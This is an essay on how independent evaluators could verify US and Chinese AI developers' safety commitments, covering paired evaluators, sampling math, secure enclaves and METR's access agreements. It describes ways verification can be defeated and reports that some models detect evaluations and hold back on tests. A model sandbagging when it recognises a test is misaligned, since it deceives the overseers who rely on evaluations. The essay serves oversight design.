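METR's critics in Washington have different concerns from a critic in Beijing. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR has also said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say that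 the research community has always been small, and that people from the developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

If the spokesperson's dates are right, nobody was investigating a company while their spouse sat on its foundation's board. But the investigator whose spouse has since joined the board would have to be recused from METR's next investigation of OpenAI. The defence that the community is small is probably true, but to B it would sound like an admission. It explains why the conflicts are hard to avoid without removing them.

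The links to effective altruism have become a political liability. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half its funding from the US federal government.

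A chief executive's opinions on immigration have no bearing on whether a log is complete. The complaint about RAND matters more, because a Chinese critic could repeat it word for word. The American group treats federal money as evidence that METR is part of a self-appointed class of overseers, and Beijing could use the same money to argue that the US government controls METR.

These attacks might even help METR a little in China, since it is hard to present an organization as an arm of the White House while White House officials are complaining about it. But if the administration told American developers to use another evaluator, METR would lose A before B had to make a decision. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead, which would bring back the problem of inspection by a rival.

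### What Congress would think of work in China

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security jointly published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the two chairmen compare Chinese AI with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They write that the developers of AI models increasingly "answer to Beijing". They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, a practice known as distillation.

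The report's twelve recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Other parts of the government were already moving in this direction. In October, the Department of Homeland Security barred technology from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, from federal civilian agencies' IT systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). A draft bill from April would have the government identify Chinese entities that copy American models and consider sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

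None of this targets evaluators, and some of it could favour them. The House report also calls for systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The Star found that a draft House spending bill from May 2026 included an initiative leading to "verification approaches for potential international agreements". So Congress has some interest in scrutinising Chinese developers, but much less in vouching for them.

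An evaluator that gave B a clean attestation would be vouching for it, and the companies most likely to be in B's position are under suspicion. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as developers of the models in question. The final report adds that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, so a sceptical member of Congress could use this point to dismiss any favourable result.

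A worse problem would arise if an inspector going through B's records found proof that B had copied A's models. The inspector would have promised to keep it confidential, and telling A would end the attestor's work in China. If the attestor said nothing and the copying came out later, a House committee would want to know why an American nonprofit had protected B. A and B could settle this in advance, for instance by agreeing that the attestor never opens training data, but the attestor would then know less about B's models.

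### Whether export rules would stop the work

American law might restrict the work even if the politics allowed it. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and they can treat sharing technical knowledge with a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. They exclude information that is already public. Other provisions restrict Americans' support for certain weapons, military and intelligence uses in China, even when they export nothing.

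An inspector at B spends most of an inspection gathering information by reading logs and interviewing engineers, and neither activity obviously exports anything. But bringing unpublished testing software on a laptop is an export. If the inspector tells B that its barrier to the internet has a hole and explains how to close it, that may count as passing on technical knowledge, even though a conscientious evaluator would want to give such safety advice.

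The answer also depends on which company B is. Zhipu, which makes some of China's strongest open-weight models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company something the regulations cover normally needs a licence, even for ordinary software that could go to other Chinese customers without one. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. If Zhipu does work for that force, the provisions on military support could also apply.

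An American evaluator could therefore probably inspect an unlisted Chinese developer if it used published methods and returned only a verdict. But if the tests are public, B can train its models to pass them, or to score badly when that suits B better. It would be prudent for the evaluator to ask the Commerce Department for an opinion in advance, but then the US government would have approved the inspection plan before B saw it.

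A mixed team is more acceptable to B, but if its Chinese members examine A in California, A may need a licence to show them some of its technology. Part of the team could therefore be unable to examine A.

### Holding both sides' secrets

Spies from either country might target an attestor that held both companies' secrets. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House China committee that Chinese companies and the Communist Party are waging an escalating campaign to steal and subvert American AI. Chinese officials would presumably expect American intelligence agencies to do the same to Chinese AI.

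B also has to worry that US authorities could obtain its records legally. For their report on Chinese models, the House committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor coding tool) and reviewed internal evaluation records. Committees can issue subpoenas if a request is refused, and courts can order disclosure. If METR kept B's records in Berkeley, Congress could ask for them on the same grounds, even if METR had signed a confidentiality agreement with B.

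The best protection is to have nothing to hand over. Evaluators already limit access to sensitive information. METR stores some sensitive material so that only approved devices can decrypt it, and Apollo Research puts each new project at its highest secrecy level until someone justifies lowering it. A and B would need a stricter arrangement in which the evidence never leaves the site. Inspectors would work in a closed room at B, lock their notes in a safe there, and leave with only the attestation.

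That would protect against theft and demands for documents. It wouldn't stop a committee from questioning the inspectors in person, or a spy agency from recruiting one. It also means the inspectors would work on B's premises and probably on B's computers, which B could tamper with. Bringing their own computers would raise the export questions again. If A later suspected a mistake, a second team would need B's permission to recheck the work.

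Keeping everything on site also makes the attestor's neutrality matter more. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about verifying and auditing as if the science were further along than it is. Companies rarely make safety claims in a standard form that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public so that people don't have to rely on opaque judgment. If the evidence stays on site, outsiders have to rely on the attestor's judgment without being able to check it.

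A and B can reduce the damage a biased inspector could do by choosing a promise that takes little judgment to check. Whether a log ran every day is close to a yes-or-no question, and a biased inspector would have to lie outright about it. Whether B's model could do a week of an AI researcher's work takes much more judgment, so bias could affect the answer without anyone lying. The example promise includes both, but A and B could drop the capability level and require the safeguards on every model. That would be somewhat less convenient for them, but it would remove most of the need for the inspector's judgment.

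The attestor could go further and split into two offices, one that examines A and another, in China or a third country, that examines B, with no shared files or staff. A burglary at one office would then expose only one company. The American inspectors would never enter a Chinese laboratory, which should make them easier to defend before Congress. American law would still apply to any American citizens who worked in the other office.

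But the branches would share a name and a board. If the board sits in Berkeley and can dismiss the head of the Chinese office, B will treat that office as American. If the board can't dismiss the head, METR's name alone gives A no particular reason to trust the Chinese office.

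## The case for paired evaluators, one in each country

With paired evaluators, A and B may not need a single evaluator that they both trust. An American evaluator examines A and a Chinese evaluator examines B, using a shared protocol, and each then re-runs some of the other's tests. Each developer learns about the other from an evaluator in its own country that has repeated some of the original tests and got the same results. Unlike two offices of METR, each evaluator would have its own board and a reputation in its own country.

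Pairing evaluators would also provide part of what Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-4, which is several teams with no shared dependencies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the US and China would each verify that the other's domestic enforcement works. Pairing would partly answer that question.

### Checking before trusting

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) makes a Chinese case for this kind of checking. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating has the order wrong. Cold War arms control used satellites, inspections and seismic monitoring (including Soviet-American seismic stations) so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. In the same spirit, Dong wants third parties to run replicable safety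 tests. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, held by at least one party besides the developer.

According to Dong, Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them. A safety pledge that no outsider verifies does little to reassure Washington. A replicable test helps with both complaints, because a suspicious party can rerun it instead of arguing about who ran it the first time.

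But replication doesn't settle what to test. Dong accepts that the two sides will keep disputing where the red lines belong and where the test data come from, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong therefore wants verification to be continuous and jointly designed, not a one-off certificate.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reaches a similar position from Harvard's Kennedy School, arguing that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. 张 (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, argues in the Chinese business press that companies selling in both countries will face higher costs if each country demands entirely different tests. 张 therefore recommends that standards bodies and research institutes make some of the methods compatible, starting with less political subjects such as watermarking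 and privacy. Starting there would be sensible, since the evaluators could find the faults in a common protocol before a promise between A and B depended on it.

### The protocol, step by step

Paired testing works best on a promise with a number in it. Suppose A and B each promise not to use any model internally that can solve more than 100 of 200 set research tasks. (This is stricter than the earlier example, which allowed stronger models under safeguards.) The evaluators would then proceed as follows:

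1. **Agree on the claim.** Both evaluators write down what counts as a model, what counts as solving a task, and how much time and computing power the model gets. "B's models are safe" is too vague for anyone to check twice.
2. **Exchange sealed tasks.** Each evaluator writes half of the tasks, encrypts them and gives the other a copy that it cannot yet open. Nobody can swap in easier tasks later, and neither developer can train its model on them.
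3. **Run the tasks at home.** On the day of the test the evaluators exchange keys. The Chinese evaluator runs all 200 tasks on B's models, with the safety filters off, and the American evaluator does the same at A.
4. **Log the results.** The log records each task, answer and score, along with a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters. Each evaluator then sends the other a fingerprint of the whole log, so that nobody can quietly edit it afterwards.
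5. **Re-run a random sample.** Each evaluator submits a sealed random number. They open both numbers together and use the sum to pick which results to re-run, so neither can steer the choice towards results it knows are sound.

The American evaluator then tells A whether B's results held up, and the Chinese evaluator tells B whether A's did, without either passing on scores. The American evaluator will still have seen how B's model performs on some hard tasks, so B has to trust it with a small part of its secrets, though far less than a full inspection would reveal.

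A's engineers could also write some of the tasks for B. They have the strongest motive to make the tasks difficult, and under this protocol they never have access to B's model.

### How much a random sample would catch

If *k* of *N* logged results are false and the other side re-runs *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false result is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

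If 20 of 200 results are false and an evaluator re-runs 20 of the 200 at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 89%, assuming a re-run always exposes a false result. If a re-run exposes a false result only half the time, the chance falls to about 65%.

In the example, 20 false results would mean that B's model solves 120 tasks and someone has recorded 20 of its successes as failures. A model that solves 102 would pass with only two false entries, and a sample of 20 would probably miss both. B gains nothing by recording failures as successes, so the evaluators can ignore the 100 logged successes and draw the whole sample from the 100 logged failures, which improves their chances of catching a false entry without enlarging the sample.

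| Tasks the model really solves | False entries needed to pass | Chance of catching one, sampling 20 of all 200 results | Chance, sampling 20 of the 100 logged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 105 | 5 | 41% | 68% |
| 110 | 10 | 66% | 90% |
| 120 | 20 | 89% | 99% |

So a sample will probably catch a large breach but miss a small one, which is roughly what A would want. In the earlier formula, if the chance of detection is 89%, a clean result raises A's estimate that B is keeping its promise from 0.7 to 0.96. If the chance is 19%, the estimate rises only to 0.74.

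The sample can also raise false alarms, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If 2% of honest results change on a second run, about a third of honest developers will show at least one mismatch in 20 re-runs. Mismatches could be much more common on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Recording the software settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) would help, as would running each task several times and comparing success rates. A single mismatch should lead to more re-runs before anyone makes an accusation.

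### Ways to defeat the scheme

The easiest way for B to cheat is to supply a different model. If B hands over a weaker model than the one it uses, the Chinese evaluator will honestly log the wrong model's results and the American re-runs will match them. The evaluators then have no chance of catching the breach, even if the Americans re-run all 200 tasks. If A thinks a cheating B would do this half the time, the 89% chance of catching a breach falls to about 45%, and a clean result raises A's confidence that B is complying from 0.7 to only 0.81.

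The fingerprint in the log shows that both evaluators tested the same model, but not that B's staff use it. To check that, the Chinese evaluator could rerun some of the requests B's researchers made in February on the tested model and compare the answers with those the researchers received. The American evaluator could hardly do this, because the requests would show what B was working on. The check would also miss a model running on a separate cluster whose logs B never mentions.

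The model's behaviour could also make the test unreliable. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the evaluator Neo Research that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect when they are being evaluated. American models have shown the same ability, as METR's doubts about the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. If a model recognises a test and holds back, it will probably hold back again in the re-run, so replication doesn't correct a mistake that both evaluators make, although it does catch a person who altered the log.

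Promises about conduct are a bigger problem, because nobody can repeat past conduct to check it. In the original example, B promised that a human would sign off before a model started a training run. An American evaluator can reread February's sign-off records in April, but that won't reveal whether they were forged. If B sent the evaluator a fingerprint of its records every evening, the evaluator could detect later changes, but not entries that were false when B wrote them.

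People might notice what the records don't show. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one way to verify developers' claims, because it lets employees credibly confirm or contradict their employers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms for checking limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some aren't ready to use and some may be undesirable. Most of the 28 also require someone with access to B's staff or offices. In a paired arrangement that person is the Chinese evaluator, so A mostly has to take the Chinese evaluator's word about B's conduct.

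If A and B promise only to run safeguards, with no capability level, a biased inspector can do less damage. But pairing inspectors adds most to capability tests and least to records of past conduct, so a promise written for a pair has more reason to include a capability level than one written for a single inspector.

### Testing a model with hidden questions

The American evaluator needs a way to re-run its sample on B's model without revealing its tasks or learning B's secrets. AVERI and Google DeepMind tested a possible method in the summer of 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the problem they faced. An evaluator that tests a model over the internet normally sends its questions in readable form, so the developer can see them and train on them. Otherwise, the developer has to hand over the model's parameters, which developers almost never do.

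In the pilot, AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. AVERI sent in encrypted questions from an unused reserve set kept by MLCommons, an industry group, and Google put in the parameters of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The enclave ran only after both had approved the code. AVERI alone could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

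Approving the code was difficult because it also contained trade secrets. The designers, led by Andrew Trask of the privacy-software group OpenMined, split each program into small pieces and let its owner hide the sensitive ones. The hidden pieces could use only operations from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could in principle approve code it couldn't read, because that code couldn't leak AVERI's questions. But adapting all of Gemini's code to this system was too much work, so AVERI accepted that some proprietary code would stay outside the restrictions.

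The method hides the questions from the developer and the parameters from the evaluator. In the A and B example, the American evaluator could run its sample from California and save its unused tasks for the next quarter. B would also not have to host American inspectors.

It still leaves both sides with a good deal to take on trust:

- **The host.** Google's own services signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system. If B or its cloud provider ran the enclave, A would have to trust B's side at exactly this point.
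- **The chips.** The pilot used Intel and Nvidia hardware. B might suspect a back door in American chips, and US export controls have long restricted sales of the Nvidia model in question to China. If B used Chinese chips instead, A would have the same suspicion.
- **The model.** An enclave can show that a particular model answered the questions, but not that B's researchers use that model.

A neutral site might ease the hosting problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both countries have verified, where they could run confidential checks. Singapore is a plausible location, since its AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation in the same pilot with its own private questions. But B would still have to bring its model there, and a leading Chinese developer may not want its parameters to leave the country in any form.

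The pilot also did not come close to testing a frontier model on research. Flash-Lite fitted on a single Nvidia chip and answered short prompts. A model doing a week of research would need many chips and several days, and probably tools and internet access that the enclave is designed to block. The technical report puts the extra computing cost below 5% and says the main expense is legal agreements and code review. That expense would presumably grow with lawyers from two rival countries involved.

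### The November 2026 paper on verification

The researchers who would have to solve these problems have begun to write about them together. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and Europe. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into concrete, checkable claims, which is the protocol's first step. It then describes three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

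Outside evaluators fit most naturally under oversight. Even with two good evaluators, a paired scheme would also need the other two approaches, because the people reading B's logs need some proof that nobody has altered them and need to know which machines B's models run on.

According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and companies. Still, Chinese and Western researchers have agreed on a common description of the problem, which a shared protocol would need as a starting point. Agreeing on 200 tasks and a pass mark would be much harder, because A and B would each know which choices favoured its own models.

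### Musk's proposal to let rivals test each other

Elon Musk's proposal would not use evaluators. In July 2026 he suggested that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, give each other time to examine new models before release and report any risks to Washington and Beijing, according to IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026). *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to step in only as a last resort.

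Musk returned to the idea in September, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reports that he proposed having the two countries' top companies evaluate one another's models before release. According to 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk said that developers cannot grade their own homework, and that a model tuned to a familiar set of tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Competitors with different tests would find different faults. Under his plan, each company would give rivals access to its model through an API, and the companies could start at once, without what he called a UN General Assembly.

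Companies would worry that a rival could use its test access to copy the model by distillation, or to learn about its technology. Musk proposes auditing the logs, since a tester who tried to copy the model would leave a trail. Audits may deter a company that the victim can sue. They are less useful between A and B, because A would discover the copying only after B had the data, and would then have to enforce a judgment in China. The House committees that accuse Chinese developers of distillation are also unlikely to approve of giving those developers early access.

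Audit logs also don't stop B from learning how good A's next model is. B would learn that from a few hundred honest test questions, and could change its own plans months before A's release. A rival also has a motive to exaggerate faults, since a safety scare might delay a competing product.

Even American companies have found this difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They had done so once, in 2025. Testing public models carries much less risk for the developer than testing the unreleased ones in Musk's proposal. His plan also covers only models that a company intends to release, whereas the promise between A and B is about what each does in private.

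Musk is right that rivals would be demanding examiners, and the paired protocol keeps some of that rigor by letting A's engineers write sealed tasks. A's engineers don't see B's answers, so they can't use them to distil B's model.

### Who could be the Chinese evaluator

Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, is the nearest Chinese counterpart to METR. On 26 November 2026 it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. A leading Chinese developer has therefore already accepted an outside evaluator on terms that an American company would find familiar.

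Concordia is also the candidate with the least connection to the state. It isn't a government laboratory or a public university, although it does policy work and, like every organisation in China, has to obey Chinese security law. Its DeepSeek assignment was a capability and safety evaluation of one model. Checking whether DeepSeek kept a promise about its internal conduct would require much deeper access, which a small organisation has little power to demand.

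Shanghai AI Laboratory has more researchers and computing power, and has worked with Concordia on a framework for managing frontier risks. But it is government-backed and builds its own large models. A would have reason to worry about both, and B might not want to show its unreleased work to a domestic competitor.

Other candidates belong to the China AI Development and Safety Network (CnAISDA). Founders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence started it in early 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Tsinghua is a public university and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution. The Beijing Academy is formally a nonprofit, but it started with government support. All three have serious technical expertise, but none could claim the independence from the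 state that METR has from Washington.

Beijing might prefer to nominate an official testing body, since the state was already building its own safety benchmark in July (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several ministries, the security services and the army have a stake in the subject, and that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks. It argues that both countries need institutions that can speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement.

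A would find Concordia easier to believe because it is more independent, but a state-backed laboratory would have more authority to make B open its records. A could tolerate a state-backed laboratory for capability tests, because the American evaluator would re-run a sample of them. For promises about conduct, A would have no such check, so the Chinese evaluator's ties to the state would matter a great deal.

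## What developers' access agreements allow an evaluator to report

A company sets the terms of an evaluator's access, whether the evaluator works alone or as half of a pair. The access agreement determines how much the evaluator sees and how much of that it may report. A and B would need to know whether an evaluator that depends on a company's permission could announce that the company had broken its promise. METR's agreements with American developers are the best evidence on this, partly because METR has published the agreements' weak points.

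### How the four-company assessment worked

For the Frontier Risk Report, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) went through the same process between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's own lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on the structure of the pilot and the negotiation of the agreements.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. Each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose.

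Of the documents this process produced, the private reports come closest to an attestation, because each concerned a single company. METR instead gave the public its view of the industry. That was sensible for a pilot about shared risks, but a finding about developers in general would not be useful to A.

The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A and B should likewise agree that they can't block the evaluator's report.

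The other terms gave the companies more control. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. Each company could also exit silently at any point before it had approved some of its non-public information for the report.

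### What METR held back

METR says that its need for good working relationships with companies was one reason it offered the silent exit in the pilot, and that this need also led it to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

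Leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary editing. It would become a bias if flattering claims were held to a lower standard, and METR doesn't say whether they were. Some restraint would suit A and B, since a false accusation could end their agreement. But they would want to agree on a written standard of proof beforehand, so that an inspector couldn't raise it during an inspection to spare a company embarrassment.

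METR is reluctant to compare companies, but an attestor in a two-party agreement would be comparing them whenever it cleared one and not the other. Anonymising the findings wouldn't work either. When METR writes that "one participant" did something, each of the four companies knows whether it was the one, but those that didn't do it can't tell which of the other three did. With only two participants, the one that hadn't done it would know that the other had.

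METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It says the companies let it see more of their internal material, and gave it more freedom over the text, than developers had previously allowed outside evaluators. It also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

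That defence is reasonable for the report METR wrote, because a conclusion about four companies can still hold when a few details about one of them are left out. But a verdict on whether B kept its promise from January to March might depend on a single log, and B would know which log mattered.

### What a silent exit hides

Suppose that 20 per cent of developers are in breach of some commitment. Compliant developers that join an assessment stay to the end 90 per cent of the time, and those in breach stay 30 per cent of the time. If outsiders can see a developer leave, the chance that it is in breach becomes

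$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 64\%$$

Now suppose that half of all developers never take part, whatever their conduct, and that leaving looks the same as never joining. With 1,000 developers the numbers come out like this:

| What the developer does | In breach | Compliant | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes part | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Joins and leaves | 70 | 40 | 64% |
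| Joins and stays | 30 | 360 | 8% |
| Is absent from the report, for either reason | 170 | 440 | 28% |

An outsider who notices that a developer is missing can raise the estimated chance of a breach only from 20 to about 28 per cent. The evaluator's silence protects the 110 developers that left, because outsiders cannot tell them from the 500 that never took part. Staying to the end is still a good sign, because a developer that does so is less likely to be in breach than one picked at random.

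These percentages are invented, and the Frontier Risk Report gives no sign that any company withdrew. *About METR* lists Amazon among METR's partners in pilot risk assessments, though Amazon is not one of the four companies in the report. Amazon probably took part in a separate pilot, since METR would be unlikely to name a company that had used its right to withdraw quietly. Readers have no such evidence about any other developer missing from the report, and METR's confidentiality rules would keep them from getting it.

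The timing of the exit makes the problem worse, because a company could see METR's findings about it before deciding whether to be counted as a participant. Companies in the pilot could leave until they approved the disclosure of their information, and they gave that approval after METR had prepared the private report.

In the table, 100 developers are in breach and join. An attestor that catches nine in ten breaches among the developers it examines fully would name 90 of them if none could leave. If 70 leave before the examination is finished, it can name only 27 of the remaining 30. If all 100 wait for a draft and those the attestor accuses then withdraw, it names none, and every report it publishes is favourable.

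A and B are in a better position than the general public because each knows that the other signed up. If B's attestation is due on 15 April and doesn't arrive, that is almost as clear to A as seeing B leave. But B could make an excuse for the delay, and if the attestor's contract forbids the attestor to comment, A might spend the next two months unsure whether B has left. A also couldn't prove to anyone else that B had left.

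### Anthropic's terms over one year

Anthropic has dealt with METR under several sets of terms in 2026, and they have generally moved in METR's favour.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Its most capable internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | No approval of the public report; could redact or anonymise its information, or leave silently |
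| Review of the misalignment section of its August risk report, published 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication and redact any part |
| Assessment of AI-driven research speed, published 5 November | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, interviews and a private version of the risk report | Could redact any non-public information |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto over findings; can require redactions in preset categories |

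The second row shows how restrictive the old terms were. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto and reported that Anthropic had made no redactions. After Anthropic's comments, they changed some wording and improved their methodology, but did not change their conclusions. METR had taken on this review before Anthropic announced its new approach, and expected different terms in future.

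Anthropic behaved well here, as far as anyone can tell. But when a developer can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it didn't block. If a developer blocked one review in five, the other four could each include an honest note that nobody had interfered.

METR has published critical findings about Anthropic's risk reporting. In May, it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (METR, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

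METR's comments on Anthropic's August report are about as close as it has come to reporting a breach, and Anthropic had supplied the evidence. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

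METR, which had access by Anthropic's permission, compared Anthropic's public statement with its private one and was able to report that the public one was less informative. A would like an evaluator to do the same at B. But Anthropic itself had provided the private statement. A company deliberately breaking a promise would not give the evaluator a document that revealed this, and these terms would not require it to. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

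### Who decides what is secret

For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, and it disclosed both. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

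In METR's main analysis of the published benchmark scores, Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. From the benchmarks alone, a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic had barely sped up or almost tripled its pace. Most of the team settled on about two, partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

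Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair argument, and it would apply with more force between A and B, because the other developer would be reading the attestation. Anthropic's announcement gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't publish, and an attestor would need those records to rule out a hidden training run.

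Redacting only the evidence does A and B no harm, since they have already agreed that the attestor will pass on just a verdict. But a right to redact might cover the verdict too. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Read literally, the same clause would let B remove a sentence reporting that it had secretly run a powerful model without safeguards, because that fact is non-public. The attestor could still disclose that a redaction had affected its findings, and A would infer a breach, but B could reply that the missing passage concerned something harmless.

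The arrangement announced in October appears to limit the developer more tightly. EconoTimes reports that METR may publish what it finds, and that Anthropic cannot veto the findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category. If one category were "capabilities of unreleased models", B could use it to redact evidence of almost any breach of the example promise.

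In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an essay for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends on who is doing the overseeing. The October terms give the public better information than it had, including notice that evidence is missing, but METR gets no power to make Anthropic do anything.

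Gyges is harsher and argues that METR also lacks the staff for the job. Six METR employees work at Anthropic. Putting six people inside each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36, roughly METR's entire staff, payroll employees included.

A and B could prevent the company under examination from deciding what stays secret. They might agree on the exact sentences an attestor can issue, such as "B kept the commitment", "B did not keep the commitment", "the evidence was inconclusive" and "B refused a request that mattered". B could not redact those sentences. If B objected to a passage in anything longer, a retired judge or arbitrator acceptable to both could read it on B's premises and rule within a few days. That would be slow and a little expensive, but such disputes would be rare if the standard attestation were only one sentence long.

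### What would make access dependable

The evaluators want firmer terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees because tests on the final version of a model come too late, as METR had argued in 2025. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea. But the argument applies well to the promise between A and B, because a contract that gave inspectors access only to B's finished products would miss everything A is worried about.

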